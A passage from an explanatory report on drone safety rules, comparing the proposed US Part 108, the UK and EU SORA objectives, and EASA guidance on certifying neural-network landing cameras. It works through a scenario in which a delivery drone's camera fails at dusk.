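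The technical case for this approach is good. A regulation that set a wind limit of 12 m/s would ground some drones that can handle stronger wind, yet that limit would have been too high for the damaged drone at Poole. An industry committee can also revise a standard faster than a regulator can amend a regulation. But until the FAA accepts a standard with numerical criteria, nobody outside the company can check whether a drone's response to rain or darkness is good enough.

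Not all the companies want more automation, however. DJI complains that the draft "would only accept drones with a high level of automation". DroneUp "unequivocally opposes removing the Remote Pilot role". It proposes renaming the flight coordinator a "Remote Operational Control Specialist", with training like that of the staff who oversee air-ambulance helicopters. Both companies have commercial as well as safety reasons for their positions. DJI, for example, says that most drones today are flown by hand, and it makes many of them.

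Pilots' groups have concentrated on collisions. The proposal would give drones priority over some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Ten organisations urged the FAA to resolve critical safety concerns before finalising the rule, in a joint letter published by AOPA (2025), the association of US aircraft owners and pilots. The letter's headings cover right of way, detecting and avoiding other aircraft, and equipment that makes aircraft electronically visible to each other. Pilot Institute, whose summary appears above, also signed the letter and is therefore a party to the dispute. TTD, a federation of 39 transport unions, endorsed the comments of the airline pilots' union and warned of new safety challenges for commercial planes.

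When the FAA reopened the consultation in January 2026, it asked only about electronic visibility and right of way. Both matter, but a drone can give way to every aircraft and still come down on a house because its camera cannot detect the roof. The demand for proof also applies to weather. DLA Piper reports that industry groups want operators with good safety records under waivers to move easily into the new system. The FAA could ask those operators how many of their flight hours were in strong wind, rain or poor light.

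### OSO 18: protection from the pilot

The UK and the EU both use SORA, in which OSO 18 covers automation that protects the drone from a person's mistakes. The US proposal would instead largely remove direct control by a person.

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, attitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. OSO 18 calls for automatic protection of that envelope from SAIL 3 upwards. At SAIL 3, no single input by the remote pilot in normal conditions may take the drone outside the envelope or prevent a timely recovery. At higher SAILs, the drone must stay inside the envelope or recover after pilot errors more generally. For instance, if a pilot pushes the stick fully forward, the autopilot limits the tilt to 25° so that the drone keeps enough vertical thrust to hold its height.

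The drone has to measure its own speed and attitude to do this, so OSO 18 does require a form of self-monitoring. But the envelope describes motion through the air, so a drone can be well inside it while the wind carries it backwards over the ground at 3 m/s. The protection can also make it harder to return. The 15° tilt limit at Poole reduced the demand on the remaining battery but left the drone too slow to fly home. A drone with such a limit should recalculate its return range whenever the limit changes.

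OSO 18 also has a gap for automated flight. According to JARUS's annex on the safety objectives, OSO 18 does not apply if the operator shows that the remote pilot is not in the control loop. This exemption makes sense for pilot error, but an autopilot can also command something the drone cannot do. SORA leaves that risk to its objectives on system design.

### OSO 19: recovering from a mistake

OSO 19 covers human errors by anyone involved in the flight, except those that threaten the flight envelope. JARUS cites a badly loaded payload that could fall off and an antenna mast that someone forgot to extend. From SAIL 3, systems that detect such errors or help the drone recover from them must follow good industry practice or, at higher levels, recognised standards. Checklists and training deal with the remaining errors.

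A weight sensor that stops take-off with a loose parcel is self-diagnosis, while a second person checking the straps is a procedure. Automatic checks work the same way on every flight, but they catch only errors that somebody foresaw. Both kinds of check failed in the Orca crash in Warwickshire, because an update had broken the software's protection and the checklist did not require the two pilots to compare their switches.

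For weather, OSO 19 would be most useful for catching a bad decision to launch. If a coordinator enters a route that the drone cannot fly back along in the forecast wind, the planning software can reject it before take-off. In principle, such software could have warned the Poole crew, although the forecast wind speed was too low and the battery failed later.

### The command link in the UK and Europe

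SORA's OSO 6 covers the link and applies from SAIL 2. The operator must show that the link's performance, its use of the radio spectrum and the surroundings suit the planned flight. The remote pilot must be able to monitor the link's performance throughout the flight. OSO 6 requires licensed frequencies only at its highest level, which applies at SAIL 5 and 6. The US proposal would require them much sooner.

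OSO 6 is mainly about keeping the link. The operator's contingency procedures determine what the drone does if the link is lost, and the containment rules limit how far it may stray. Europe's product rules, in Regulation 2019/945, more directly require drones in classes C1 to C3 that lose the link to either recover it or end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on other people. Drones in class C5, which is for flights over ground that the operator controls, must alert the pilot when the link is likely to fail or become too weak for safe flight, and again when it has failed.

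The early alert is valuable because it comes while the crew can still abort the flight remotely. At Poole, such a warning during the last 88 seconds of contact could have prompted the crew to choose a landing site and send the drone there.

None of these link rules requires the drone to check its camera. The closest requirement in SORA is OSO 5, on system safety and reliability. At SAIL 3, it requires a design that minimises hazards after a probable failure. From SAIL 4, the designer also needs a strategy to detect any failure or malfunction that would lead to a hazard, alert people to it and manage it. Below SAIL 4, SORA relies much more on the crew to notice problems.

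### Why ordinary software checks fit neural networks badly

Under DO-178C, the main standard for software in crewed aircraft, engineers first write requirements that state what the program must do. They then trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to a test that checks it, and trace every piece of code back to a requirement. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

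This works well for a rule such as "stop the motors if the height is near zero and the landing switch is pressed". Engineers can test all four combinations of the two conditions, and they can read the code to find mistakes, such as an "or" where there should be an "and".

A neural network that finds a landing pad leaves much less to check. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make up a pad in every light, so developers use labelled images in place of a detailed requirement. Training spreads what the network learns over millions of numbers, and no single number corresponds to "recognise the pad at dusk", so nobody can trace that requirement to a specific piece of code.

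Measuring how much of the code the tests run does not help either. A typical network does the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single image can run nearly every line. Testing every input is impossible, because even a 100-by-100-pixel image in 256 shades of grey has about 10^24,082 possible versions.

Conventional checks are still necessary for the program that runs the network. They can show that the drone's computer multiplies the numbers correctly and finishes in time. But if the training images contain no dusk scenes, the network will not have learned to land at dusk, even if the program runs it perfectly.

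Engineers can instead measure the network's error rate on new images. By the rule used earlier for flight hours, they need 3,000 independent dusk images without a miss to claim fewer than one miss in 1,000 at dusk. A camera taking ten images a second produces that many in five minutes, but they are not independent, because they all come from one evening and probably one neighbourhood. Other evenings may have wet roads, street lamps or a low red sky that these images do not show.

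### What European guidance adds

EASA published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance keeps the conventional process for requirements and testing and inserts a second process for learning. The developer specifies the data, collects and labels it, trains the network and tests it on separate data. After loading the network onto the aircraft's computer, the developer tests it again, because a smaller processor may round the numbers differently.

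The process starts from an operational design domain, a precise description of the conditions in which the network must work. For a landing network this could include light level, sun angle, height above the pad and visibility. To write it, the designer has to decide whether the network must work at dusk, a decision that the weather objectives OSO 23 and OSO 24 do not require.

During operation, the system must check that its inputs stay within this domain and warn its users when an input falls outside it. EASA distinguishes between the range of the inputs and their distribution. Suppose the training images cover light from 10 to 100,000 lux and heights from 5 to 100 metres, but all the dim ones were taken below 20 metres. An image taken at 50 lux and 80 metres passes both range checks but should fail a distribution check, because the training images don't include that combination.

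The guidance also calls for monitoring the outputs and training users in what to do after a warning. It does not set a detection rate or an acceptable number of false alarms for a drone's landing camera. This omission is significant because the monitors in the 2026 landing study either missed many errors or rejected many good answers. A designer could install a monitor that satisfies the guidance but still leaves the drone unable to land in poor light.

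The second issue covers systems that assist people or work alongside them and leaves more advanced automation for later. A landing network fits this scope reasonably well if its pilot has several minutes to choose another site. A network that has to land a drone after a lost link, when nobody can overrule it, is closer to the more advanced automation.

In November 2025 EASA proposed turning much of this material into formal specifications and opened the proposal for comment until February 2026. The proposal sets out general requirements for trustworthy AI, which EASA plans to apply to particular parts of aviation through further rules. It therefore does not by itself require every delivery company to put a light monitor on its drones.

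An industry standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US, is supposed to supply more of the method. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and its American counterpart SAE have been writing it jointly, and it was still a draft at the end of 2025. Its first edition concentrates on networks that learn before they enter service and then stay fixed. This suits drone vision, because a network that changed in flight would no longer be the one the engineers had tested. But it also means that a fleet that meets unfamiliar dusk conditions needs a new, tested version of the network before it can handle them.

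### A camera fails at dusk

Suppose a delivery drone is flying away from base on a calm evening, 20 minutes after sunset. It navigates by satellite and needs its camera to find clear ground for landing. The light is so low that the images are blurred, but the camera still delivers them and the command link works normally.

The drone is five kilometres from home, with an airspeed of 16 m/s and 480 seconds of usable battery. The return would take 313 seconds, leaving 167 to spare. Each further second outbound uses one second of battery and adds one second to the return, so the drone can continue for about 84 seconds and still get home. In the wildfire experiment, pilots without an alert took 67 seconds on average to respond to poor visibility, and half of them never responded.

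| Rules | Must the drone detect the problem? | What must people do? |
|---|---|---|
| US Part 107, with a waiver | No | End the flight once they know, or have reason to know, that the drone is unsafe |
| US Part 108, as proposed | Depends on the accepted standard and the manufacturer's limits | Follow the manual, and report an unplanned landing |
| UK and EU, SAIL 2 | No | Notice the problem and use a contingency procedure |
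| UK and EU, SAIL 3 | Only if the design needs this to work in the conditions in its manual | The same |
| UK and EU, SAIL 4 and above | Yes, if the failure would lead to a hazard | Respond to the alert |
| EASA's machine-learning guidance, where it applies | Yes, if the light is outside the network's domain | Follow the procedure for that warning |

Part 107 bans pilots from continuing a flight when they know or should know it is unsafe. Without a monitor on the drone, they may have no reason to suspect a problem. Adding a good camera monitor therefore has the awkward side effect of requiring a company's pilots to stop flights more often.

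Part 108's requirement for stable flight would not end this flight, because the drone is stable. OSO 18 would not end it either, because the drone is inside its flight envelope and the pilot has made no wrong input. OSO 19 might have helped before take-off if planning software had compared the landing time with the camera's light limit. The link satisfies OSO 6 and lets the pilot order a return as soon as someone notices the problem.

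At SAIL 4, the case could depend on whether a camera failing at dusk counts as a malfunction. The CAA's definition of a malfunction includes operation outside specified limits, so the failure would clearly count if the manual gave a minimum light level. Without such a limit, the designer could argue that the camera was working normally in low light.

A working link can also delay the automatic response. If a drone starts its fail-safe only after losing contact, it will keep flying towards a dark garden while the link works. The operator therefore has to set a separate trigger for the camera, such as a return to base after ten seconds of images below the light limit. Floodlights on the landing pad could then give the camera enough light for the drone to land, provided that darkness was the camera's only problem.
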